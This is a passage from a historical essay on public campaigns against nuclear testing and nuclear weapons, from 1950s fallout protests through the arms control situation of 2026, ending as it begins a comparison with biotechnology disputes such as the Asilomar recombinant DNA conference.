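The Japanese authorities tried to reassure shoppers by checking tuna against the strictest available safety standard. According to Higuchi's *Political Fallout*, the checks turned up more contaminated fish and set off a national panic, and worried housewives then led a movement against the bomb. In June 1956 an American and a British committee both gave reassuring accounts of genetic damage, but they disagreed about the cancer risk from strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions. Campaigners on both sides of the Atlantic then argued that testing should stop as a precaution.

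The chemist Linus Pauling and two colleagues drafted the campaign's most famous petition after he spoke in St. Louis in May 1957. More than 2,000 American scientists signed it within a few weeks, and in January 1958 Pauling took it to the United Nations with over 9,000 names from around the world. A month later he debated the physicist Edward Teller on television. Paradowski (2023), in *Scientists Campaign Against Nuclear Testing*, reports that Pauling blamed fallout for cancers and for thousands of disabled children, while Teller said fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight.

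Both could have been roughly right. If fallout raised each person's risk of a fatal cancer by 1 in 100,000, no individual would have much reason to worry, but it would cause almost 30,000 deaths among the nearly 3 billion people then alive. The real scientific dispute was whether very small doses do proportionate harm, which was extremely hard to measure. People also disagreed about whether it is moral for a government to impose a tiny risk on billions of people who have not agreed to it.

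The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in 1957 with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. A later advertisement showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock looking anxiously at a little girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." In May 1960 thousands filled Madison Square Garden for a SANE rally. Then a senator alleged that communists had infiltrated the group. SANE barred communists and revoked the charter of its New York committee, and Pauling and several others resigned.

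Women Strike for Peace started in Washington in 1961 and had no such central control. Its organisers claimed that 50,000 women across the country left their housework and jobs to protest on 1 November that year. Many protested as mothers, worried about fallout in their children's milk.

### Strontium-90 in baby teeth

The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet* explained to parents how strontium-90 gets into children's bones and teeth. It comes down with rain and snow, plants take it up from the soil, cows eat the plants, and children drink the milk. Their bodies then build it into bone and teeth because it behaves chemically like calcium. About half of the strontium-90 in people's diet came from milk.

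The committee, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis, started collecting baby teeth in December 1958. The physician Louise Reiss organised the work, and volunteers held "Tooth Roundups" in schools. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the laboratory opened in 1961 and shielded its counter with steel from a First World War battleship, which was too old to contain fallout.

The shielding was needed because the amounts of strontium-90 were tiny. Teeth from 1951 contained about 0.17 micromicrocuries per gram of calcium, or roughly one radioactive decay every two and a half minutes, according to *Baby Tooth Survey* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Levels then rose steeply up to 1954. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* gives the commonly quoted figure that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as a child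 born in 1950.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Science and Advocacy Ended Dangerous Nuclear Testing in the United States* says evidence of this kind ultimately convinced leaders to sign the 1963 test ban. The fifty-fold figure can't have convinced them, because children start to lose their baby teeth at about six, and those born in 1963 wouldn't have reached that age until around 1969. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, presented results from the survey to the Senate in 1963, but they must have come from children born years earlier. The survey measured exposure, not illness. The UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* notes that the original researchers, who collected 320,000 teeth, never followed up the children's health.

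Still, the reasons people had given in 1946 for not worrying about the bomb applied much less to fallout, which was landing on pastures in peacetime, whether or not a war ever came. Robey (2017), in *The Atomic American*, treats fallout as personally threatening in a way that earlier warnings about war had not been. A mother in St. Louis couldn't do much about Soviet bombers, but she could send in a tooth and ask her senator to support a halt to tests, which would stop new contamination. The figures came from her own city and from people outside the government, which had lost much of the public's trust by keeping its measurements secret. Strontium-90 also had several of the qualities that Slovic later found people dread: nobody had chosen to be exposed to it, it might kill, and it fell on children who gained nothing from the tests.

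In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, so fallout did not necessarily frighten people more than war did. Warnings about fallout seem to have been better at getting worried people to act, but nobody at the time ran an experiment to compare them with warnings about war.

### What the polls say about fallout

Graham doubts that fallout had much effect on wider public opinion. The share of Americans who could say something fairly accurate about fallout did rise from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, the largest increase in knowledge he found on any nuclear issue. By 1957, 52% thought it was a danger. But in 1961, 61% did not think there was enough of it in the air to be a danger yet. Between 1958 and 1963, only about 10% to 20% gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop testing or for supporting a treaty.

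Graham thought it mattered more whether the Russians would stop too. In a 1955 survey of Americans, 80% said their country should not stop testing hydrogen bombs and 15% said it should. The interviewers then asked the 80% about an agreement under which every country, including Russia, would stop, and 62% of them thought it a good idea. That is about 50% of the whole sample, and adding the 15% who would have stopped anyway gives 65% in favour of a mutual ban.

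Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, made the mistake of calling for an end to large hydrogen bomb tests without making clear that the Soviet Union would have to end them too. President Eisenhower, who had access to confidential polling, attacked the proposal as one-sided and won easily. He then moved towards a treaty himself. Graham thinks campaigners repeated Stevenson's mistake for years by talking about fallout and a pause in testing instead of a treaty that bound both sides.

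He probably takes this too far, since people asked for one reason may leave out a second that matters to them. Graham also says the public only weakly supported the *moratorium*, the pause in testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958. Yet Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, cites a survey in which 77% of Americans wanted to continue it a year later. That support depended on Soviet behaviour. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, a poll in Minnesota found 89% in favour of American tests.

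### How the treaty came about

The negotiators' hardest problem was verification. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere, but in the early 1960s a small underground test was hard to tell from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted any ban on underground tests to include inspections on Soviet soil. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought Kennedy would accept two to four inspections a year and persuaded his colleagues to agree to two or three. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt cheated.

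SANE's co-chairman, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, helped calm Khrushchev down. Wittner's *Looking Back* recounts how Cousins carried messages between Khrushchev and Kennedy and spent six hours with Khrushchev in April 1963, until Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a dramatic speech about peace and wrote a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used for the address at American University on 10 June. On 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground.

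Public opinion probably helped the test ban treaty most in the Senate, where a third of the members can block a treaty. Graham counts 23 senators who regularly opposed Kennedy on related issues, so opponents needed only about a dozen more to block it. Then several polls showed large majorities for the treaty, and opposing it began to look unrewarding. Kennedy also promised the military a vigorous programme of underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

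### Did protest constrain governments?

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Disarmament movement lessons from yesteryear* (2009) that the moratorium and the treaty were due in large part to the public uprising against testing. According to the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, he also credits public pressure with Truman's decision to explore the Baruch plan, and observes that governments did more about arms control when the disarmament movement was strongest. His *Resisting the Bomb* uses formerly secret government files to trace how officials tried first to repress the protests, then contain them, and finally accommodate them.

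The private remarks are his best evidence, because officials had little reason to flatter protesters in confidence. In 1956 the American ambassador to the United Nations complained to colleagues that the atomic bomb had got "a bad name", which "seriously inhibits us from using it". Graham's documents show that Eisenhower also often mentioned public opinion as a reason to negotiate. But officials may cite public opinion to support a position they hold for other reasons. The matching peaks are weaker evidence, because an event such as Bravo can alarm protesters and diplomats at the same time.

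At a Wilson Center event, David Patterson, a historian who had edited the US government's published diplomatic records, agreed with Wittner's broad argument but called the movement only one of several important influences on mostly pragmatic leaders. Stan Riveles, a retired arms negotiator, remembered responding to the movement every day, but also that officials had a lot of freedom and worked hard to change the public's mind. A reviewer in New Politics accepts that fear of offending the public helped to prevent the use of nuclear weapons, but thinks Wittner sometimes overstates the movement's successes. Pearson (1999), in *Resisting The Bomb*, asks whether the victory belonged to the movement or to statesmen influenced by their people's anxieties.

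Paradowski gives most of the credit for the test ban treaty to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the superpowers close to nuclear war and made both leaders readier to compromise. The crisis explains the treaty's timing well but not its contents, because the United States had already proposed a draft quite close to the final version earlier that year. It would also be odd for two sides motivated only by fear of war to agree on a measure that did so little to reduce their arsenals.

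Underground tests stayed legal because a ban on them would have been hard to verify. The generals could accept a ban on atmospheric tests out of self-interest, since the United States had shown by 1957 that it could test large bombs underground and so had less to lose. The protests partly influenced the development of underground testing. Higuchi describes how American opponents of arms control developed it to contain fallout without ending all tests. Public anger about contaminated milk made such a method more valuable, and once it existed, governments could satisfy much of the public without giving up new weapons.

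The timing is also evidence against the simple account that protest forced the treaty through. Eisenhower rejected a test ban in June 1954, three months after Bravo, and kept that position through about three more years of public controversy. He changed course after winning an election against a man who had campaigned to stop tests, and after the personnel and the technology had changed. But American polls can't measure the pressure from Japan, India and Europe. Graham cites two scholars who think foreign opinion persuaded the State Department to support the moratorium.

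The campaign probably had the most influence on which tests governments gave up. Without fallout, they would have had far less reason to single out atmospheric tests. The campaign had much less influence on whether they kept developing weapons. Cousins mattered at a critical moment, but hardly any other campaigner had his access to both leaders, so we can learn little from his success about what marches and petitions achieve.

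Graham also thinks Kennedy chose a limited treaty without knowing how popular a complete ban on both sides would be, a claim that is harder to check. Some of Kennedy's advisers later said he regretted the choice. But in a private count in May 1963, a complete ban was ten votes short in the Senate, and the two governments still disagreed about inspections. Better polling might have changed some Senate votes, though it would not have settled that disagreement.

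### Testing underground and the collapse of activism

The treaty worked as a public health measure. Strontium-90 in milk and children's bones fell sharply. France and China didn't sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years, but Higuchi notes that no country to declare itself a nuclear power after them has tested there.

The arms race continued after the 1963 test ban treaty. Paradowski counts nearly 500 American and Soviet tests between 1945 and 1963 (about 28 a year) and more than 700 between 1963 and 1981 (about 39 a year). In 1975 the physicist Bernard Feld called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". Higuchi adds that underground testing hid the remaining damage to health and the environment from the public, and that people directly harmed by the earlier tests got little attention.

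Public interest collapsed almost at once. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its earlier conventions, but it attracted only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. The share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. Apart from a dispute over missile defence in the late 1960s, nuclear weapons remained a minor public issue until the late 1970s.

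Boyer considers two popular explanations for this and finds them incomplete. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face, which he called "psychic numbing". Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and the arms companies. Both causes were already present in the 1950s, when activism was growing, so neither can account for a sudden drop after 1963. Boyer offers five reasons of his own:

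- Treaties and better relations with Moscow made the danger seem smaller.
- Underground tests were invisible, and memories of Hiroshima were fading.
- The government promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical wonders.
- Nuclear strategy became a specialist subject, and the theory of *deterrence*, that neither side would attack if both could retaliate, was reassuring.
- The Vietnam War took over the attention of activists and the news.

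The first two fit the timing best. The editor of the *Bulletin* was already describing a changed national mood in January 1964, more than a year before the United States greatly expanded the war in Vietnam. The war matters more as a reason the movement didn't recover, although a group of students at the University of Wisconsin had dropped the issue of nuclear testing as early as the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam.

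The relaxed mood after the treaty was also partly rational. A nuclear war was probably less likely in 1965 than in October 1962, even though both sides had more bombs. But the campaign had taught people to associate the danger with fallout in their milk, and the milk was becoming less contaminated. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament and nuclear tests came ninth on an agenda that was mostly about Vietnam. Three years later SANE dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

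## Nuclear weapons: missile defence, the freeze and the ban treaty, 1969 to 2026

In 1969, the year SANE dropped "Nuclear" from its name, people in several American suburbs were fighting the Army over nuclear missiles. Two years earlier the government had announced Sentinel, a system of interceptors meant to stop a small Chinese attack. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads because they couldn't reliably hit an incoming missile and had to destroy it from a distance. The Army wanted to put some of them near the cities they would protect, including Boston, Chicago and Seattle.

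### Missiles in the suburbs

Physicists had objected to the Army's missile defence system before most suburban residents had heard of it. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had both worked on nuclear weapons, argued in *Scientific American* in March 1968 that an attacker could defeat it cheaply by adding decoys or by exploding a warhead at high altitude to blind the radar. This argument gave families in Illinois no particular reason to write to Congress, but many wrote after scientists from a laboratory near Chicago warned their neighbours that a warhead might explode by accident. Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) say in *Once More Into the Breach* that Congress listened to the scientific critics once the Army's plan had aroused the public.

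Suburban residents feared an accidental explosion, while physicists questioned whether the missile defence system would work. An accidental explosion was very unlikely, and the government could spare the suburbs by moving the missiles. President Nixon did so in March 1969, when he renamed the system Safeguard and shifted it towards thinly populated states to defend American missile silos. That should have ended the dispute if accidents had been the only objection. But in August, after senators had heard months of testimony about whether the system would work, the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to block it, and only the vice president's vote saved it.

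In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors per site. Mian and his co-authors say the scientists' arguments led to the treaty. All three helped found a coalition of physicists that lobbies Congress, so they have some reason to favour this view, but the Senate vote supports part of it. Nixon had almost lost Safeguard and could not count on money for anything bigger, so he gave up less by agreeing to a limit. But the protests can't explain why the Soviet Union agreed. Nixon's officials argued that it would bargain only if the United States had a system to trade away, and they may also have been right.

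Some campaigners wanted to stop missile defence because it threatened deterrence, while others saw stopping it as a first step towards ending the arms race. The sociologist David Meyer uses this split in *How to Save the World* to show how hard it is to judge a movement's success. The first group got what it wanted, but the second didn't, because neither the ABM Treaty nor the missile agreement signed with it limited how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States had about 4,000 long-range warheads in 1970 and about 10,000 in 1980. When President George W. Bush took the country out of the treaty in 2002, few Americans protested.

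### The freeze

In 1980 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This "freeze" was simple enough to fit on a placard, and because it bound both sides, it avoided the mistake that had hurt Stevenson in 1956. The timing also helped, because the Senate had never approved the latest arms treaty and the Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, announced that it wanted to be able to "prevail" in a nuclear war.

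About a million people gathered in New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. Wittner reports that up to 80% of Americans supported the freeze in polls, and that it won in nine of the ten states that voted on it that autumn. In California it got only about 52% of the vote. These votes could not stop any missiles, because states don't control nuclear weapons.

Support for a freeze also dropped sharply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat or stay ahead, much as support for a test ban had depended on Soviet behaviour in the 1950s. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982 and passed a weaker one in May 1983, which the Senate rejected. The House also voted that May to fund the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have prohibited. In 1984 the Democratic candidate for president, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and lost 49 states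 to Reagan. Millions of people who told pollsters they wanted a freeze must have voted for a president who opposed it.

Reed (2024), in *Seismic Impact*, thinks the public gave up too easily once Congress and the president had blocked the freeze. Meyer argues that the movement lost urgency because the government had partly responded. Reagan began to talk more about peace and less about winning, and negotiators went back to Geneva. Military spending kept rising, but campaigners could no longer say that nobody in Washington was trying to prevent a war.

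### Nuclear winter

On 31 October 1983, at a conference in Washington, the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues described a new danger of nuclear war. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. It would block sunlight for months, the land would freeze even in summer, and harvests would fail far from any explosion. In one of their scenarios, attacks on cities with less than 1% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals were enough to cause this.

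If the predictions of nuclear winter were right, a government that launched a large nuclear attack would starve its own people even if the enemy never fired back. Those who controlled nuclear weapons therefore had a new reason to fear using them, and people in Brazil or India had a reason to care about a war between other countries.

Sagan described the theory in the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade* the day before the conference and almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. Critics accused him of putting politics ahead of science. The first model also treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the oceans, which would keep coasts warmer. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that showed much milder cooling, closer to autumn than to winter. Some later models again predict famine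 on a huge scale, even after a war between India and Pakistan, but researchers still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to cause this.

The revisions made it easier for opponents to dismiss the whole idea, although milder cooling in the growing season could still ruin harvests. In its 1985 report to Congress, however, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter might be possible. It argued that this made deterrence and missile defence even more important, so officials could accept the warning while keeping the policy the scientists wanted to change.

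### A hundred million viewers

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, aired on ABC on 20 November 1983. About 100 million people watched it, more than two in five Americans. The government took it seriously enough to send the secretary of state, George Shultz, to answer questions on ABC straight afterwards, and Sagan discussed nuclear winter on the same programme.

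Several teams of researchers had prepared surveys to measure the film's effect:

- William Adams and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After The Day After*, used national telephone surveys from just before and just after the broadcast. They found hardly any change in opinions on nuclear policy.
- Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985), in *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*, interviewed the same people twice. They found modest effects, which differed with people's education.
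- Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout from The Day After*, found that viewers became less hopeful about surviving a nuclear war and more willing to act against nuclear weapons.

The film could make people gloomier without changing their minds about policy, so the results are less contradictory than they look. Many viewers had little room to change their minds. In a 1984 survey by the Public Agenda Foundation, 89% of Americans agreed that nobody could win an all-out nuclear war. A viewer who already believed this could find the film harrowing and still give the same answers the next morning. People who say they are willing to act also may not do so, and surveys taken within days or weeks can't show who later joined a campaign.

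A small change could still have involved a lot of people. If pollsters interview 500 viewers before a film and another 500 afterwards, the two results can easily differ by 6 percentage points by chance alone, so the pollsters would probably miss a real change of 3 points. In an audience of 100 million, 3% is 3 million people, three times the crowd in Central Park. Surveys of this size can rule out a mass conversion, but they can't rule out that a film recruited enough activists to matter.

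Reagan saw the film about six weeks before the public did and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He added that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. He didn't cancel the new American missiles that were about to arrive in Western Europe.

### Who deserves credit for the 1987 treaty?

Four years later Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It eliminated all of the two countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

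| Date | Event | Which explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1981 | Hundreds of thousands protest in Western Europe against the coming American missiles | Protest |
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes the "zero option", under which neither side would have such missiles | Protest in Europe, or Reagan's own aims |
| April 1982 | Reagan says that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" | Protest |
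| November 1983 | The American missiles start to arrive, and Soviet negotiators walk out | Neither government gave way to protest |
| January 1984 | Reagan makes a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union | Reagan's own aims, or the coming election |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes power | Soviet reform |
| October 1986 | The two leaders discuss abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik but disagree over missile defence | Reagan's own aims and Soviet reform |
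| February 1987 | Gorbachev stops insisting that a deal on these missiles wait for limits on missile defence | Soviet reform |

Wittner gives protest most of the credit. He notes that Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms control treaty his predecessors negotiated, but later signed one and championed abolition. However, Wittner counts the zero option as part of this change, and Reagan proposed it only ten months after taking office, before the freeze campaign peaked. European protesters are more likely to have influenced that proposal. Some American officials also liked the zero option because they expected Moscow to refuse it.

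Jeffrey Knopf makes a more limited claim in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998). He argues that protest can push a government towards negotiations by threatening it at elections, changing alliances among politicians, and giving sympathetic officials ideas and arguments. He thinks the freeze helped to get Reagan into talks on long-range missiles in 1982. Meyer likewise counts Reagan's statement that nobody could win a nuclear war as a small result of the freeze. The timing fits both claims, and Reagan made that statement in a radio address in which he also told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them.

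But the talks of 1982 produced no treaty, and the INF Treaty of 1987 came when the American movement was much weaker. Meyer traces the influence of protest by looking for policy changes that are hard to explain without it. He doesn't rely on officials' memoirs, because leaders like to take the credit themselves. The method is sensible, but the INF Treaty is a poor case for it because the treaty has two other possible explanations.

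One explanation is Reagan himself. He had disliked nuclear weapons for decades, and the political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that he turned towards cooperation in January 1984, 14 months before Gorbachev took power, because he feared an accidental war. These views can explain why Reagan was ready to deal with a reformer, but his conciliatory speech that January did not by itself bring a treaty any closer while the old Soviet leadership was in charge.

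The larger change was in Moscow. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West, and he accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. He was also willing to give up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans. Protest may have helped here too, though indirectly and in ways that did not require 100 million Americans to watch a film. According to Reed, Gorbachev's advisers took up ideas that Western scientists and peace groups had been discussing for years. Mian and his colleagues describe how American and Soviet scientists showed that foreigners could monitor Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing from inside the Soviet Union. Meyer adds that Reagan's return to arms control gave Gorbachev room to reform.

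Soviet reform therefore seems the most important cause of the treaty's timing and scope, while protest more plausibly helped bring about the earlier talks and change of tone. But the protesters had wanted NATO to cancel its missiles in 1983, and if they had succeeded, the United States would have had much less to trade in 1987.

### A treaty without the nuclear powers

The next large campaign focused mostly on governments without nuclear weapons, which could write a treaty without permission from Washington or Moscow. Doctors and peace activists founded the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in Australia in 2007. Earlier campaigns had argued about missiles and the balance of power, but ICAN and its allies presented evidence about burns, radiation and hospitals that couldn't cope. In July 2017, 122 non-nuclear states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear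 Weapons, and ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

The treaty prohibits developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It has 75 members, and another 26 countries have signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they are a majority of the world's countries, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

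Supporters hope the ban treaty will make nuclear weapons shameful, as an earlier treaty did for landmines. The United States never joined the landmine treaty but for many years mostly behaved as if it had. The comparison now looks weaker, because Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty out of fear of Russia. They reversed their decision to give up a weapon of fairly minor military value, and governments with nuclear weapons consider theirs far more important.

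The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that members adopted a declaration rejecting nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy". They also agreed on an international mechanism to help people harmed by nuclear weapons and tests, but they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Even if the treaty never eliminates any warheads, this help could matter a great deal to people near the old test sites in Kazakhstan or the Marshall Islands.

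The campaign shows that activists can get an issue onto the international agenda against the wishes of the most powerful states. But the treaty can reduce the danger only if someone pressures the countries that have the weapons. ICAN can do this openly in Britain, France, India or the United States. It is much harder in Russia and China, and practically impossible in North Korea.

### Arms control in late 2026

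The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each and China's at more than 600.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time. The United States didn't accept because it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In the February podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those six months ended in August with no new treaty.

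The United States and Russia now have no binding limits on their long-range nuclear arsenals. The president of the UN General Assembly said this was the first time since 1972, but there have been earlier gaps, for example between December 2009 and February 2011. The two governments were already negotiating New START when that gap began, whereas they now have nothing close to a successor.

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way talks on cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed to the same statement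 41 years earlier, as Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) points out. Reagan's 1982 concession to the protesters has outlasted every treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, perhaps because governments can repeat it without giving anything up.

Limits on testing have lasted longer. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty extends the 1963 ban to underground tests. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). It still isn't in force because it requires ratification by several more countries, including the United States and China. The major powers have stopped test explosions voluntarily. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and only North Korea has tested since, most recently in 2017, according to Hall's *30 years later* (2026).

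That restraint is now less certain. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) point out that nuclear testing is the Department of Energy's job, not the Department of War's, and that later statements by senior officials didn't make clear whether Trump meant explosive tests.

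Verifying limits on nuclear testing has also become a problem again. In September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to NNSA (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with allegations that China tests in secret. Setting off a small nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity can muffle it, making it harder for distant instruments to detect. Kennedy's negotiators faced a similar difficulty in 1963, and the public is no better able to resolve it now.

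### Why attention faded

Since the freeze, the number of nuclear warheads has fallen by four fifths, from a peak of about 63,000 in 1985 to about 12,500 in recent years, according to Reed. Much of the fall came after the Cold War, when hardly anyone was protesting. It was reasonable for people to worry less in 1995 than in 1983, but it is less obvious why so few worry now. Mian and his co-authors estimated in 2021 that almost 2,000 warheads were ready for launch at short notice, and ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference* calls the risk of nuclear use arguably the highest since the Second World War. ICAN, as a campaign, has a reason to say this, but the loss of New START and the war in Ukraine make it at least plausible.

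Public opposition to nuclear weapons persists. In a 2020 survey, two thirds of Americans, including majorities of both parties' supporters, agreed that no country should be allowed to have them. Mian and his co-authors call this support "mostly passive". People can agree with such a statement without knowing who has the weapons or giving up anything else they want from a politician.

Meyer thinks large movements start when experts and politicians disagree about nuclear policy and the losing side turns to the public. The movement then fades when the government appears to have the problem under control. He prefers this explanation to the view that people simply get tired, and it explains why protest weakened after the treaties of 1963 and 1972 and again when talks resumed in the 1980s. It also means that a partial success can remove the pressure to meet the movement's other demands.

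By his account, 2026 should be a promising time for a new movement, since arms control has largely collapsed and the nuclear powers are spending heavily on new weapons. Yet nothing comparable to the freeze has appeared. It may still come, since the Central Park rally took place about three years after the last arms treaty ran into trouble in the Senate, but the theory is hard to prove wrong if it allows a delay of any length.

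Two other changes probably matter. First, nuclear weapons no longer leave traces that people can find in their milk, and nobody is proposing to put interceptors near their homes. Second, control of nuclear policy has returned to the people with the most at stake. Mian and his co-authors describe how members of Congress educated by the freeze movement gave way to others with different concerns, which left nuclear policy mainly to members with bases, laboratories or weapons companies in their districts, along with strategists and lobbyists. Olson would have expected this, since a few companies and towns share American spending on nuclear weapons that may exceed $1.5 trillion over several decades.

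Small groups can still try to influence particular decisions. In 2020 about 250 members of Mian's coalition contacted Congress about 400 times, asking it to support extending New START and to remove $10 million for preparing nuclear tests. Both happened, but many other groups also wanted them, and the incoming president, Joe Biden, already supported the extension.

In the summer of 2023, *Oppenheimer*, a film about the building of the atomic bomb, filled cinemas. That August, activists marched to the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes components for American nuclear weapons. Meyer thought it hard to see more than a couple of dozen people in the organisers' own photographs.

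## Biotechnology: from recombinant DNA to mirror life

Most of the atomic scientists warned the public after the bomb had destroyed two cities. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments before anyone had been hurt. Biology has since had several similar disputes, which are useful to compare because different people raised the alarm and the dangers turned out differently.

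| Case | Who raised the alarm | How public it became | Main decision | What happened to the feared danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | The scientists doing the work | Scientific meetings, then city halls and Congress | A short pause, then safety guidelines that officials later relaxed | No known epidemic |
| Biological weapons, from 1969 | Scientists and members of Congress | Open debate in the United States, secrecy in the Soviet Union | A treaty ban without inspections | The Soviet Union broke the ban, and one accident killed at least 66 people |
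| Genetically modified crops in Europe, from 1996 | Environmental groups, newspapers and a few scientists | Extremely public | No new approvals for more than five years, then strict labelling | No sign of harm from eating approved crops, but some harm to wildlife in farm trials |
| More transmissible influenza, from 2011 | Other scientists and a government advisory board | Heavy press coverage, little public campaigning | Full publication, then repeated pauses in research | No known outbreak from these experiments |
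| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Scientists, some of whom had hoped to make them | Private meetings, then a public warning | Recommendations, and refusals by some funders | Nobody has made them |

### The biologists' pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine genes from a bacterium with those of a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

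Other biologists had similar worries, and in 1973 a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into them. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine others published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists to put off two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards. One type could have made bacteria resistant to more antibiotics. The warning was hard to dismiss because the signatories included several of the people who had the most to gain from the new technique.

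About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Berg chose whom to invite. The organisers admitted 16 journalists, who had to agree to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter saying that biologists should not make such decisions without public participation. Participants received copies but never formally discussed it at the meeting.

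They did discuss their legal liability. On the third evening a law professor described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and suggested the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. The organisers then worked through the night on a statement, and the next day all but four or five participants voted for it. Cobb, a historian of genetics, argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) that the participants accepted rules of their own because they feared stricter ones from the government.

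The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommends that precautions match the estimated risk. The safest experiments required little more than white coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory. The most dangerous permitted experiments required airlocks, showers and microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments were considered too dangerous to do for the time being. The statement also recommends starting with strict precautions and changing them as scientists learn more, since many of the hazards might prove smaller than they seemed.

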